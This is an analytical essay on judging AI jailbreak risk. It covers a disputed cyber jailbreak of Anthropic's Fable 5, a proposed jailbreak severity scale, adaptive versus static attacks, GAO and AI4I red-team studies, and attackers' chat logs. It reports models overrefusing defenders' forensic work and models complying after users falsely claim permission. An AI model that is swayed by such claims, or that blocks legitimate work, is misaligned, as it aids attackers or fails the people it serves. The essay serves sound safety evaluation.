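Kahn notes that the jailbreak, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't address whether the jailbreak could help an attacker find a single flaw that is hard to find. A direct test would be to make the reworded request on code whose flaws Opus 4.8 reliably misses. If Fable 5 missed them too, or the request triggered its classifiers, Anthropic's conclusion would hold for the technique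 and not only for Amazon's examples.

Without that test, an official could agree with everything Anthropic said about the examples and still worry. Suppose, for illustration, the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the technique gives an attacker everything Mythos 5 can do, and a 90% chance that it gives an attacker nothing new. On a task like the Firefox one, the expected gain would be 8 points (10% of 80), although the demonstrated gain is zero. That might justify a few days of urgent testing, but whether it justifies withdrawing a model from everyone is a separate question.

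#### The weaker models may be under-guarded too

Anthropic emphasised that other models find the same flaws "without requiring a bypass". This supports its case, but it may also mean the other models help too much. Herrera and Nolan describe a demonstration by Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, who said he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". CNAS reports that in April the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one of the models in Anthropic's comparison.

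If every developer may allow whatever its competitors allow, no developer has a reason to be stricter. One company's mistake can then become the standard for the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' safety policies, found that several measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across all the companies over time.

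Comparing Fable 5 with other models is still a sound way to judge what one jailbreak added for the attacker, however lax those models are. Blocking help in Fable 5 prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, and an attacker who had the choice would probably avoid a service that keeps all traffic for 30 days. But the comparison is a poor way to decide how much help the whole industry should give. That question seems closer to what worried Jassy, and a directive aimed at one company could not settle it. CyberScoop notes that the restrictions left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws.

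#### The baseline rises and small gains add up

*A* also increases as new models appear. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier argues that the problem is the general growth of AI capabilities, not any particular model. Moussouris expected many foreign and freely downloadable models to match Fable and Mythos within months. As they do, attackers will be able to do more overall, but the gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 will shrink towards zero.

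The comparison test measures each new model only against the best one already available, so a developer could pass it every time and still contribute to a large total increase in attackers' effectiveness. If each new model, once jailbroken, made attackers 5% more effective than the previous best model did, each release would look minor, but after 15 releases attackers would be about twice as effective (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

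Small gains can also compound within one attack. Suppose an intrusion takes eight steps and a jailbreak raises the attacker's chance of success at each from 80% to 85%. The chance of completing all eight rises from about 17% to about 27%, an increase of roughly 60%. A tester who looked at only one step would report a gain of five percentage points and might call it negligible. The gains compound this much only if the same jailbreak helps with every step, which is one reason a jailbreak's breadth matters.

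### The fix and its cost

Moussouris had warned that the behaviour in Amazon's paper "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. The classifier that Anthropic then trained partly supports her warning. Anthropic says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases, which is a fix in a narrow sense. But it also flags a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

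Even a small increase in wrongly flagged requests can affect many people. If a programmer sends 200 coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags an extra 1% of them, the programmer gets two more interruptions a day. A company with 1,000 such programmers gets 2,000 more a day, nearly all of them affecting people who did not intend an attack.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that the organisations most in need of help lose most, because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and few of these organisations will ever qualify for Mythos. She also writes that other leading models would find the bugs reported in Amazon's paper. These two points are in some tension. If Opus 4.8 finds the same flaws, a defender who falls back to it loses little beyond time and patience. Defenders lose more when Opus 4.8 misses harder flaws that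 Fable 5 would have found, but attackers would also gain most from finding those flaws. If a classifier greatly hinders defenders on such work, it also hinders attackers to some extent, unless they can bypass it.

Anthropic's position has a similar difficulty. If the technique gave attackers nothing, the company accepted more false alarms to block it but prevented almost no harm. The new classifier makes more sense as a precaution in case the technique could do more than Amazon's examples showed, or as a concession to get the controls lifted.

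A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. "They were overly confident," the source said. The source is accusing Anthropic itself of having a false sense of security. To support that accusation, the government would need evidence that the technique led to something dangerous, because if the finding was minor, Anthropic's confidence was justified.

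### Anthropic's severity scale

After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early version of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), appeared at the start of July. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
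| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs once they know the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
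| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational", however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines a level up to CJS-4, or "Critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

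Reviewers may raise that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something that is itself severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

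Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (an old way of attacking databases through the text that users enter), like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

The rule about zero makes the first axis far more important than the others. On Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would presumably get a zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0. If a reviewer gave it a 1, the other three scores would count, and at least one would be high because the technique had become easy to obtain. An attacker might have had trouble getting it when Amazon first reported it in confidence, but by June 15 the wording was in a Fortune headline. A one-point disagreement about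 gain could therefore move the finding from the bottom of the scale to well above it.

Adding the scores can also underrate a severe jailbreak. One that gives expert-level help gets 4 for capability gain, but if it works on only one flaw, takes great skill to use and stays secret, its total may be no higher than 4. A broad, easy and public jailbreak that gives only slight help could score more. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, since a severe result from a narrow technique is one of its reasons for raising a level, but the rating then comes from the reviewer's judgement and not from the formula.

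### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability to show how capability gain changes over time. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to log their activity. It let outsiders run their own code on vulnerable servers, and its disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to patch them.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, *A* would have been close to zero and the gain enormous. This is because the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems whose owners didn't know they were exposed. Anthropic rates this case as severe.

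If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it, so *A* is about as high as *J*. Scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else had changed.

Zero is clearly the right rating for that one answer, but it is much less certain as a rating of the jailbreak. A jailbreak is a method, and an attacker today would have no reason to use it on Log4Shell. They would use it to look for an unknown flaw, and if the model found one, the gain could be as large as in the 2021 example. A present-day model may also recognise Log4Shell only because its training data described the flaw, so finding it again is weak evidence that the model can find new ones. Rating Amazon's technique by its success on known flaws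 has the same problem.

Reviewers compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of the review, so a slow review can also produce a lower score. Suppose that in June a jailbreak unlocks something no other model can do, but by September a rival model can do it. A reviewer who starts in September will find no gain, even though attackers may have had the summer to use the jailbreak. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level protects against this only if someone scored the jailbreak early.

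Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and does not fall when attackers find other ways in. Anthropic's scale depends on the attacker's alternatives from the start. That makes it better suited to deciding how urgently to respond, but two reviewers with different tools in mind can score the same evidence differently.

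CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26. Two of them, universality and diffusion, closely resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. A third, "unlocks", rates how dangerous the newly available help is, with help already available elsewhere at the low end. The fourth, "depth", has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that keep working through a long conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. That distinction would have been useful for Fable 5, because the UK institute's testers got single answers within hours but needed days to extend their jailbreak to multi-step tasks.

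The proposals also differ in who would do the scoring. Anthropic says it will use its scale to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks, so the developer can end the scoring by judging that its own model gave attackers nothing new. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and run it against other companies' models before rating it. Trying variants of Amazon's technique would have shown whether it worked on harder flaws, and running it on other models would have given the public a second source for Anthropic's comparison.

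## When a guardrail only appears to work

A guardrail that stops one version of an attack may let the next version through. If a developer tests only with attacks it already knows, it can record a near-perfect score for a guardrail that protects very little. This can happen without any cheating, because testers can credit the guardrail when the attacks failed only because they were weak.

### Image classifiers and the hidden gradient

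Researchers encountered this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before the current chatbots. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier choose the wrong label. Attackers usually find these changes using the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They slightly change every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat, while keeping the total change below a fixed limit.

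By 2018 several new defences seemed to withstand this method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Their designers claimed that all nine held against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the classifier reads the picture. The rounding usually erases a very slight change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has no direction to follow. But a somewhat larger change, still invisible to a person, survives the rounding and can fool the classifier as easily as before. Some other defences alter each picture at random, so the gradient is different every time. Others pass the picture through such a long chain of calculations that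 the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes too large to use.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each type. They got past rounding and similar steps by running the classifier normally but calculating the gradient as if the step were absent or much smoother. They dealt with random changes by averaging the gradient over many random versions, and with long chains by rewriting the problem to remove the chain. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set. Four of the seven, when used alone, classified none of the attacked pictures correctly.

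The two defences that had not hidden the gradient kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues refuted none of the designers' claims about the better one, so its fairly unimpressive 47% was the most trustworthy result among the nine defences.

The paper also lists symptoms of a misleading test. An attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse than one with less. If attackers who cannot see inside the classifier beat those who can, or if an attack fails even when it may change the picture without limit, the attack is malfunctioning and its failure doesn't show that the defence is strong. The MLCommons benchmark had a similar symptom, as three of its eight language models looked safer under attack than when asked directly.

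### Static and adaptive attacks on language models

A static attack, such as a list of published jailbreak prompts, is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. Attackers rarely have a gradient to follow with language models, but they can read a refusal and reword the request.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that researchers had largely gone back to static tests when they turned from images to language models. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences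 let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks, but over 95% once the attacks could adapt. The team checked the successes by hand to make sure they were not the result of lenient judging.

This is strong evidence that a low success rate for static attacks is nearly worthless on its own. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, without monitoring that could close an account, and deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten and did not measure how much work it took. Their results therefore don't contradict a developer that claims only to make jailbreaks slow and difficult.

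But such a developer would still need adaptive tests to support its claim. The outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and all of them failed on cyber requests, but that test was static. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who could adapt their attacks, got through within hours.

### AI4I's test of three Claude models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) later ran both kinds of attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes the study, which used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, hacking and child safety. An openly available AI model with its refusals removed wrote the jailbreaks instead of a human.

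The attacks belonged to four families:

- Static disguises put the request through one of six fixed changes, such as an encoding or a role-play template.
- Persuasion rewrote the request once, with a more acceptable-sounding reason, and did not react to the model's reply.
- Iterative rewriting read each refusal and tried again, up to 12 times.
- Tree search tried several rewordings at once, developed the promising ones over up to three rounds and dropped the rest.

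A fast automated scorer flagged possible successes during the attack. Five AI judges from five companies then rated every flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated it harmful. When the attack used iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the scorer had flagged.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
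| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A tester who used only the static disguises would have recorded 17 successes in nearly 47,000 attempts on Fable 5, a very reassuring result. Tree search succeeded more than 100 times as often, and about half of the successful searches against Fable 5 needed only one round.

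Franco concludes that the models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is fair if "reliably" means that an attacker with many different harmful requests will get answers to some of them, though the attack usually failed on any one request. Franco also argues that at millions of interactions a day, such success rates would produce a steady stream of harmful output. This does not follow from the figures, because they are success rates for deliberate attacks, not ordinary conversations. The amount of harmful output depends on how many people run such attacks, which the study did not measure.

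### When declining to answer is protection

Fable 5 looks considerably safer than Opus 4.8 in these results, but part of its lead comes from how often it returned nothing. An empty reply can't be harmful, so each one lowers the attack success rate. To compare all three models fairly, Franco pooled the tree-search and persuasion attempts, the only two attack families run in full on all of them. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of these attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%.

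Franco then recalculated the rates using only attempts that got a reply. A written refusal still counts as a reply here.

| Success rate among attempts that got a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappears for tree search but remains for persuasion, so Fable 5 really was better at handling the persuasion requests it replied to.

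An attacker who gets no reply from Fable 5 has gained nothing, and the classifiers are meant to block dangerous exchanges before the model can answer. But whether the missing replies were protection depends on what happens when the attacker tries again.

Dividing the overall success rates by the rates among answered attempts implies that Fable 5 replied to about 52% of tree-search attempts. If the missing replies are random, each attempt has a 48% chance of getting no reply. An attacker who repeats independent attempts would then need about 20 on average to succeed against Fable 5 (1 / 0.0502) and about 12 against Opus 4.8 (1 / 0.0852). A script can make eight extra attempts in minutes, so the missing replies would be a minor delay unless the developer noticed the attempts. If Fable 5 instead always declines the same 48% of requests, this kind of attack would fail on nearly half of the harmful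 requests, however often the attacker tries. Both cases give the same score, but repeating the unanswered requests would distinguish them.

The comparison among answered attempts is also weak, because the two models answered different sets of requests. If Fable 5's classifiers had removed mainly the requests most likely to end in a harmful answer, the rest would have been harder to jailbreak, and its rate among answered attempts should have dropped too, but it barely did. One explanation is that the classifiers removed requests fairly indiscriminately. Another is that Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.8 on the requests that both answered, and its classifiers offset this by removing riskier requests. The pooled figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

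Cybersecurity, one of the subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers cover, is a clear exception. Tree search got harmful hacking answers on 11.4% of requests to Opus 4.8 (83 jailbreaks) and 0.6% of requests to Fable 5 (four jailbreaks). Across the other nine categories, the rates were about 8.2% for Opus 4.8 and 5.5% for Fable 5. Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in three of those nine, including misinformation and politics. Someone who took Fable 5's low overall rate as a sign of good protection on every subject would have a false sense of security about those three.

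All 7,826 requests in the study were harmful, so refusing too much could not lower a model's score. To find out whether a model refuses only what it should, testers also need to send harmless requests on the same subjects and see whether it answers them.

A request that got no reply in a test may also get an answer in Anthropic's apps, because they fall back to Opus 4.8. If all the missing tree-search replies were classifier blocks, and attacks then succeeded against Opus 4.8 at its own average rate, the combined success rate would be about 9% instead of 5%. Opus 4.8 is much weaker at hacking, so this matters little for the most dangerous cyber requests, but an abusive message does about the same harm to its victim whichever model writes it.

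### The newer model's regression

Fable 5.1 came out after Fable 5, but both families of attack tested on it succeeded more often. Over the pooled attempts, attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was largest for persuasion, which takes the least effort of the attacks in the table that do more than apply a fixed disguise. A single rewording worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, almost as often as a full tree search. On requests about psychological manipulation, the pooled rate for Fable 5.1 reached 45.6%.

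Under tree search, the rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with the newer model, and the rate for hacking requests stayed low at 1.1%. Some other categories got worse, so a customer would have been wrong to assume that the newer model was either at least as safe in every category or worse in every category.

The size of the regression is uncertain because AI4I used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole change, because the two attacker models are similar in size and come from the same family. Franco also argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both attacks and should not have improved the child-safety figure.

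The last of these arguments is doubtful. Persuasion gets only one message, so a better writer may help persuasion much more than tree search, which can discard bad attempts. Franco also supports the argument by saying that the tree-search gap between the two Fable models is exactly zero among answered attempts, but the study's results are 9.7% and 12.1%. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but AI4I has not done so. Franco is suitably cautious in concluding that the direction of the change is defensible but its exact size is not.

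### Refusals that go on to comply

Franco read a small random sample of the Fable 5.1 persuasion answers that all five judges had labelled harmful. About a fifth of the sample opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these then gave the requested content. One opened with a refusal to help with emotional abuse, then listed the abuser's tactics as things to recognise.

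Franco is right that judges have to read such answers to the end. It is less clear that all of these answers should count as serious. Charities publish lists of manipulation tactics so that victims can recognise them, so the example may be a real miss that gave the attacker almost nothing. Another answer in the sample set out all seven steps of a scheme to deceive someone, which is harder to excuse.

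The rates also depend on how many judges have to agree. Fable 5's pooled rate is 4.45% if one judge is enough and 0.82% if all five must agree. It is the safest of the three models under every rule. Opus 4.8 comes last when one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 comes last when at least three must agree.

The study's other limits could make its count of jailbreaks too low or too high. The judges saw only answers that the fast scorer had flagged, so they could not catch harmful answers it had missed. Nobody has checked the confirmed jailbreaks by hand on a large scale, so some may be false positives. The iterative attack on Fable 5 covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories because of a software fault.

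Franco also warns that the tests did not model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which would further reduce an attacker's success. It is unclear how far this applies to Fable 5's own classifiers. AI4I reached the models through a hosted gateway, and the many empty replies and near-zero hacking results suggest the classifiers were running. The lack of monitoring is a more definite gap, because an ordinary customer who sent thousands of harmful requests from one account would probably lose that account. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models respond to attacks than of how far a real attacker would get.

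### Four chatbots that refused at first

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested complete products under ordinary conditions. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO investigators tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini undercover in spring 2026. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb attack with mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. It did not publish which chatbot gave which result.

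The safeguards reacted in all four tests by denying requests, removing information or suspending the account. Each time, the investigators got past them with common techniques and had an attack plan in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the GAO investigators began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on every platform. They then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and those worked. This closely matches the difference between static and adaptive attacks. If GAO had stopped after the prewritten prompts, it could have reported that all four guardrails held.

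According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% met the policy. Yet ChatGPT had also produced information that GAO considered viable for an attack. Both findings can be right, because a plan for an attack can consist mostly of answers that would be harmless on their own. A safety review that grades each answer separately can therefore miss the plan.

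The account suspension also came too late to keep the information from the investigator. Brinsa writes that one company suspended the undercover account after the testing had ended. A late suspension might still stop a real attacker's next conversation or lead to a police report, but a developer that counted this one as a success would be giving the guardrail credit for acting even though it hadn't prevented the disclosure.

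ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, so nobody can estimate how often such an effort would succeed. The companies say they have since improved their safeguards. The tests took place before Fable 5's launch in June, so they are not evidence about its classifiers.

GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information wasn't new, but adds that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving weeks would be a real gain for an attacker. However, GAO's outline of its methods mentions no comparison team using only a search engine, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measurement.

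Four successes in four tests are hard to dismiss as evidence that a safeguard can be bypassed. All four products refused at first, so the tests are also good evidence that an early refusal proves little. They are incomplete evidence of a false sense of security, which also depends on whether someone trusted the safeguards too much. Brinsa reports that Anthropic conceded in its letter to GAO that a determined tester who lies about the purpose of a request can sometimes get harmful content. If the company believes this, it is not overconfident in that respect. A parent or a member of Congress who had seen a chatbot refuse one alarming question might well have been overconfident.

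### Real attackers' prompt logs

GAO's investigators and AI4I's attacker program both imitated criminals. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of records that real attackers left while using AI programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed the records online.

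Most of the attackers got the models to comply, and Talos found no sophisticated encodings or tricks. Usually, the attackers only had to say they had permission. Some said they owned the equipment they were targeting, and others described the work as a security competition or authorised bug-hunting. They often didn't have to provide proof.

In one case, a model correctly described a bulk email campaign as close to phishing because the recipients had no connection to the sender. The user then claimed that the addresses came from his former customers. The model reversed its judgement and supplied an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other sources. Talos found that the records contradicted the user's claim.

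In the AI4I results, the Claude models resisted static disguises very well, but the people in these logs hardly used such disguises because lying about their purpose was easier. A test made up of encoded prompts can therefore measure protection against a method that few real attackers need.

In some cases the guardrails had some effect. One user with little programming skill asked for tools to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own network. The model objected repeatedly once it was clear he controlled nearly 2,000 television devices, but it had already delivered the basic tools. Other models asked would-be bug hunters for proof of authorisation, and one refused to make changes to a live system whatever the user said. In another case, an attacker lost a lot of time to one model's refusals before he switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The refusals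 stopped the first model from helping but probably did not prevent the harm.

Talos concludes that guardrails "are not functioning as expected" on any of the platforms. The logs support this for the attackers who appear in them, but they don't show how often guardrails fail against attackers in general. Someone who was firmly refused at first might have given up and left little for Talos to find, so the sample probably contains too many successes. Talos also could not always tell whether a user was a criminal or a professional with real permission. A model that helps an authorised tester is working as intended, even if the conversation looks the same as one with a criminal.

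### Why blocked harmless requests prove little

A guardrail can block a large share of harmless requests but only a small share of harmful ones. People often judge a guardrail by how often it gets in their way, so when a chatbot refuses even to discuss an old virus, they may assume it would never help someone write a new one.

Ordinary use reveals almost nothing about how many harmful requests a guardrail catches, because such requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guardrail mistakenly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,995 requests. If the guardrail misses every harmful request, it blocks 4.995% of all traffic. If it catches every one, it blocks 5.095%. No user could notice the difference. Because the total consists mostly of mistaken blocks, a developer that published only that figure would tell the public almost nothing about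 how well the guardrail protects anyone.

The two rates can move in opposite directions when attackers adapt. A filter that reacts to words like "malware" and "exploit" will block many defenders, who have no reason to avoid those words, while attackers can learn to avoid them. Talos found little or no sign that any guardrail had reacted to one group that gave its AI agents small, separate tasks in neutral wording.

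Defenders' material can also look more dangerous than an attacker's request. In a newsletter item on what it calls the "safety penalty", Cisco Talos cites a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response. Such data contains traces of what the attackers did, so a model that reacts to those traces may refuse to help the victim's investigators after another model has accepted an attacker's carefully worded request.

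Making a classifier more cautious does add protection, but a large number of mistaken blocks is evidence only that the developer chose a cautious setting. A poor classifier on a cautious setting can annoy as many people as a good one does and still miss far more attacks, especially from people who reword their requests after each block.

Testers can measure whether a guardrail responds to danger or only to the subject of a request by using matched pairs, such as a request from a company checking its own server and one from an intruder who wants the same check on somebody else's. A good guardrail blocks many more of the intruder's requests. If it blocks both equally often, it is reacting only to the subject. The test becomes much harder, and more realistic, when the intruder also claims to own the server, because the two requests may then be identical.

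No classifier can separate identical requests, however cautiously it is set, so the developer needs information from outside the conversation. Cisco Talos argues that organisations should choose their own guardrails and be able to lift specific ones temporarily when someone with authority approves it. That would have helped a company in Hugging Face's position, which knows who its own investigators are. It helps much less with a public chatbot, where the only evidence of permission is the user's word. Vetting users in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5, addresses this problem more directly.

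## What unsuccessful attacks prove

Developers often defend a guardrail by reporting that people attacked it for many hours without finding a universal jailbreak. No number of failed attacks can prove that nobody can break the guardrail, because the next attacker may try something new, and a single universal jailbreak would refute the claim. Failed attacks can only put an upper bound on how easy the guardrail is to break, and that bound applies to attackers who resemble the testers.

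### The 1,000 hours behind Fable 5

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". In the system card, Anthropic is less definite, estimating that the roughly 100,000 attempts in the public part of the bounty correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours". That estimate is plausible because it implies about 100 attempts an hour, and two of Anthropic's other tests averaged about 80 and 114 attempts an hour.

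A bigger problem is that the people who spent those hours were attacking Opus 4.8, paired with a separately trained probe, rather than Fable 5. A smaller, private competition did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If each took as long as an attempt in the public competition, they total only about 20 hours of work, though they may well have taken longer. Anthropic acknowledges that its identity checks and the competition's short duration limited the number of submissions, and that participants could not run highly automated attacks.

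Help Net Security repeated the figure of more than 1,000 hours when it described how Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it did not mention the substitute model or the other limits. Its readers could easily have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

Anthropic gave readers some warning in the next sentence of the announcement, which said that outside organisations had also failed to find universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". In long-form agentic tasks, the model carries out many steps itself, using tools. The restriction matters because AISI's testers already had their jailbreak for single questions.

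Whether AISI's jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. A footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". AISI's method did not meet that definition because it completed several malicious steps only some of the time. Someone who cared only about single questions might still have called it universal. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic left out the restriction to long tasks and wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak after "thousands of hours in total" of testing by governments, private organisations and its own staff.

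### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a clean record proves. Suppose every hour of testing has the same chance *p* of producing a universal jailbreak, independently of the other hours. The chance of finding none in *n* hours is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

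Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

If attackers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper confidence limit on their success rate is 0.3% an hour, or one success per 333 hours. At that rate, 10,000 attackers spending an hour each could find about 30 universal jailbreaks without contradicting the test. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 hours without a success can't establish that.

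Attackers also need far fewer than thirty, because one attacker can publish a working method for the rest. To have the same 95% confidence that 10,000 hours of attacks would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one universal jailbreak, a developer would need to show that the success rate is below about one per 195,000 hours. That would take almost 600,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

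### Why the hours are not independent trials

The rule of three assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to break the guardrail, but testers differ greatly in skill. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 hours came from people as good as AISI's team. For attackers of that quality, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26% on the chance of success per hour, which rules out very little. The other 990 hours are evidence about less skilled attackers.

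Many testers also start with the same published jailbreaks, and the hundredth person to try a method that doesn't work adds almost no evidence. If 1,000 hours of work contained only 100 hours' worth of distinct ideas, the limit would rise from one success per 333 hours to one per 33.

Later attackers build on the work of earlier ones, so the chance of success per hour can rise over time. Trajectory Labs, for example, adapted an earlier method for its Firefox jailbreak. A first month with no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence about the sixth month, even if the guardrail stays the same.

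A few days of failed attacks with a strong method can be better evidence that a safeguard works than hundreds of hours of failed bounty attempts. AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026 as a way to produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days trying to apply it to Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. The firm found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks. This is fairly good evidence for the safeguards, because the technique had already beaten other strong defences. But this was one team's attempt, and AISI might have done better with its own technique.

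### A clean bounty, then a public challenge

Anthropic had made a similar claim about Constitutional Classifiers, the design that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are modelled on. A public test soon made that claim out of date. To build these classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, uses AI models to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

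*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty in 2024 in which participants tried to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on all ten. Anthropic announced the result in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) and opened a week-long public challenge on February 3, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

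| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
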